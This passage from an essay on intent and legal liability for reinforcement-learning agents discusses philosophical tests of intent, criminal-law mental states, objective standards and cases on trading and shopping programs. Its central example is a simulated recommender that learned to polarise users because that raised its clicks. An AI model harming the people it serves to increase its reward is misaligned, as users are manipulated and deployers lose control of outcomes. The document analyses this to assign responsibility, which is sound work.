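They apply two ideas from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. The first is a condition on belief, that the person acts because they think the action might bring about the result. Under the second, a test of failure, someone intended a result if they would have failed in what they were doing had it not occurred. The man who burns down his garage for the insurance money has failed if he doesn't get the money, but not if his neighbour's car survives.

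A Q-learner can't tell us whether it has failed, so Ashton and Franklin propose looking for disappointment in its values. A natural measure in Q-learning is the prediction error. The agent at S takes action b, which has an expected value of 9. If it arrives in Y and Y is now worth 0, the error is −9, which looks like disappointment. If a fault instead sends it to X, which is worth 10, the error is 0. The test can therefore show that the agent was seeking a return of 9, but not that it was trying to reach Y.

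That might be right, since someone who needs cash may not care which machine it comes from. But a person who walks to one machine and ends up at another would notice, whereas the Q-learner's values are the same in either case.

The test is also hard to apply to policies that have no value estimates, such as a PPO policy deployed without its critic. An observer could estimate the values by running the policy many times in a simulator, but the disappointment would then exist only in the observer's calculation.

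### Are necessary means intended too?

Ashton and Franklin also hold that an agent intends whatever is necessary to get the result it intends. This matters for model-free agents because harmful effects are often means to a reward. The simulated recommender that polarised its users got more clicks because they became more partisan. In the simplified calculation, the 23 articles it showed after polarising the user got about 17 clicks. The same articles would have got 23 × 0.4 = 9.2 clicks if the user's opinions hadn't changed. The shortfall of about 8 clicks would count as disappointment, and the polarisation would count as an intended means.

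A person can depend on a means without knowing about it, though. A child who has never heard of electricity intends to light the room when she switches on a lamp, but she doesn't intend the current to flow through the wire, even though the lamp needs it. We say that people intend the means they know about. The recommender's Q-values contain no such knowledge, since they would have fallen just as much if the user had closed the app.

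Kasirzadeh and Evans's test is to retrain the recommender with its influence on opinions turned off. The test works even for an agent without a world model, because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. If the retrained policy differs from the original, the recommender learned the original partly because that policy polarised people.

Ashton and Franklin admit that their view has the awkward result that an agent can intend outcomes while having no idea of the consequences of its actions. The analogy with human habits doesn't remove the difficulty, because a driver who brakes automatically also knows what brakes do, and wouldn't touch the pedal if a mechanic had just explained that it was connected to a bomb. In people, System 1 works alongside knowledge that can interrupt it, but a frozen Q-table has no such knowledge.

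It seems better to say that training *selected* the recommender's policy for its effect on users. Similarly, hearts pump blood because pumping helped animals survive, and we can call pumping the heart's function without supposing that the heart intends anything. Saying that the policy was selected explains why the behaviour exists and why retraining for the same reward would probably bring it back, which is the most useful part of the permissive view, without implying that the agent foresaw the harm.

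### Acting, and acting for reasons

Philosophers who write about reinforcement learning place the systems it produces between mere mechanisms and people who deliberate. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends the practice of calling these systems agents. Supervised learning, which trains a network on examples with correct answers, also produces systems that respond selectively to their inputs, but reinforcement learning is sensitive to the *instrumental value* of outputs. Its systems do well over a whole episode by exploiting how an output changes what they will encounter next.

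The distinction applies to the robot in the corridor. Going right from A earns no reward, and training reinforces it only because it puts the robot in a better position for its next move. The robot doesn't have to predict that position, so a Q-learner with a table could count as an agent on this account.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) concluded that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He made a stronger claim about systems that use a model of the environment to search forward, arguing that they can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

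The Sokoban planner is hard to place in this scheme. Its designers didn't give it a model to search, but its network forms and revises routes. It has a good claim to acting for reasons if that depends on what a system computes. The claim is weaker if acting for reasons requires comparing the value of different outcomes, because the network doesn't seem to add up the penalties for each route.

Other accounts require more for a system to count as an agent. According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential property of agency is the ability to form counterfactual models of what one's actions would lead to. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require action grounded in beliefs and desires, and define rationality as coherent action that follows from a world model. A Q-table fails both standards. Much of this disagreement is about which systems to call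 "agents", since all sides can accept that the Q-table lacks predictions and that training made it effective.

### How the law grades mental states

Criminal law divides mental states into levels because punishment depends on them. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) surveys these levels, mainly in English and American law. The names below follow the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have adapted, except for strict liability, which is added as the lowest level.

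| Level | What the law looks for | Could a Q-table for one reward have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious aim to cause the result | At most, an aim to get reward |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | No |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | No |
| Negligence | Failure to notice a risk that one should have noticed | Only if the law sets a standard for machines |
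| Strict liability | Proof of the harm, whatever the mental state | No mental state needed |

A person can intend a result that is unlikely or unpleasant. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. A man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption was found to have intended to corrupt an official, because the bribe was his means.

English law also recognises *oblique intent*, which roughly corresponds to knowledge. Someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft for the insurance money may not want to kill the passengers, but knows that they will almost certainly die if it explodes. Ward and colleagues' definition, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, treats those deaths as unintended side effects, but an English court can convict the bomber of murder.

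Ashton's definition of oblique intent applies even if the bomb is unreliable. If it has only a 30% chance of going off, the deaths are far from certain when the bomber plants it, but they would be almost certain *if* the bomber succeeded in destroying the plane. Because the definition depends on what the bomber believes, even an attempt with a fake bomb counts if the bomber thinks it might explode.

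Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim. That makes it hard to find oblique intent in a model-free agent, because the agent is least likely to have learned about side effects that don't change the reward.

### Testing an algorithm for intent

For direct intent, Ashton proposes four conditions:

- The agent had alternatives.
- It can observe or infer the result.
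- By its own estimate, its action could foreseeably cause the result.
- It aimed at the result, or had alternatives that it estimated were less likely to cause it.

The pricing programs simulated by Calvano and colleagues could choose other prices and observe the previous period's prices. They fail the third condition for high prices because they stored how much profit tended to follow each choice, but no estimate of what the other program would charge. A planner that predicted its rival's response would meet that condition.

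Ashton also lists what any agent must have before the question of intent arises, including a causal model of its own and plans that depend on the state of the world. He acknowledges that model-free agents may not explicitly predict any result of their actions, but says they plan implicitly, because expected rewards pass back information about which future states are desirable. His later paper with Franklin develops the idea of implicit planning. His point about prediction fits better with his own definitions, because passing back a value doesn't produce an estimate of what an action will cause.

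A judge once told a jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head and look at his intent, but experts can examine an algorithm. If the agent has an explicit world model, they could look up the result it predicted. If the agent is model-free, they could extract a transition function with P-learning, but they would have to interpret it carefully because the agent may never have used it.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think current AI systems don't have intentions in the way people do, so they propose that the law hold AI to *objective standards*. Under these standards, courts would consider whether conduct was reasonable or created too much risk, not what went on inside the system. The law already judges negligent people this way. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the systems would be responsible.

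This proposal is much more workable for a Q-table. Under Ashton's definitions, an agent that predicts less can intend less. A company could then lower its legal exposure by choosing an agent that foresees nothing, which would perversely reward it for leaving out a safety feature. An objective standard removes that advantage. Ashton's definitions remain useful where a law makes intent part of the offence, as with *spoofing*, in which a trader tries to mislead the market by placing orders they intend to cancel.

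Objective standards raise the question of whom to compare the machine with. Ashton discusses the legal scholar Ryan Abbott's work on a "reasonable robot". If self-driving cars become much safer than people and the law applies a single standard to both, ordinary human drivers will begin to look negligent. This might be acceptable on the roads, where it could save lives, but Ashton doubts it would bring similar benefits in financial trading.

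### Designers and deployers

The easiest case is a person using an algorithm as a tool. If a trader builds a program to commit fraud and it does, the trader is as guilty as if they had used a telephone. The hard case is an agent that learns to do something criminal although nobody told it to. Its owner may not have intended the harm, and the agent isn't a legal person.

The rules on accomplices don't fill this gap. In English law, a person who helps or encourages a crime is liable only if somebody else commits it, and an algorithm can't commit a crime. Ashton suggests that a clear definition of algorithmic intent could help indirectly by making it harder for an owner to claim ignorance of the algorithm's intent. Courts have sometimes treated *wilful blindness*, or deliberately avoiding knowledge, as equivalent to knowledge.

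In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case in Singapore, the court focused on the programmer of a trading program rather than on the program itself. Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange lost its market data, and B2C2's program sold at about 250 times the going rate, a price its programmer had set months earlier for use when no market data was available. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake that B2C2 should have known about. The court asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and whether he had designed it to profit from other people's errors. Nobody could establish that he had, so Quoine's argument failed.

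The court could reason this way because the program was deterministic and did what its programmer had written. This reasoning works poorly for a learned policy, because a programmer who writes a reward for profit and starts the training may have no idea which prices will emerge. Looking at the programmer's state of mind when writing the code would miss the more important decision to deploy the trained policy after seeing, or failing to check, how it behaves.

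In Switzerland, artists programmed the Random Darknet Shopper to buy random items online for an exhibition, and it bought ecstasy tablets. A prosecutor considered charges but dropped them once satisfied that nobody would sell or take the drugs. The shopper chose at random, so it had no purpose in buying the drugs, but its creators had decided to send it to a market where random purchases might well be illegal.

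Deployers can also see risks that are not apparent from any single action. Suppose an agent's action has a 0.5% chance of injuring someone. Over 1,000 independent repetitions, the chance of at least one injury is about 99.3%. An agent that knew the 0.5% figure might reasonably regard each action as safe enough, but a company whose agent takes that action 1,000 times should expect an injury.

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation and what was foreseeable.

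What a company could have foreseen depends on which tests it could run, and the agent's lack of foresight does not excuse the company. A company with a simulator of its users could run Kasirzadeh and Evans's test before deploying a recommender. If the test showed that the policy depends on changing what people want, the company would have information that the recommender lacked.
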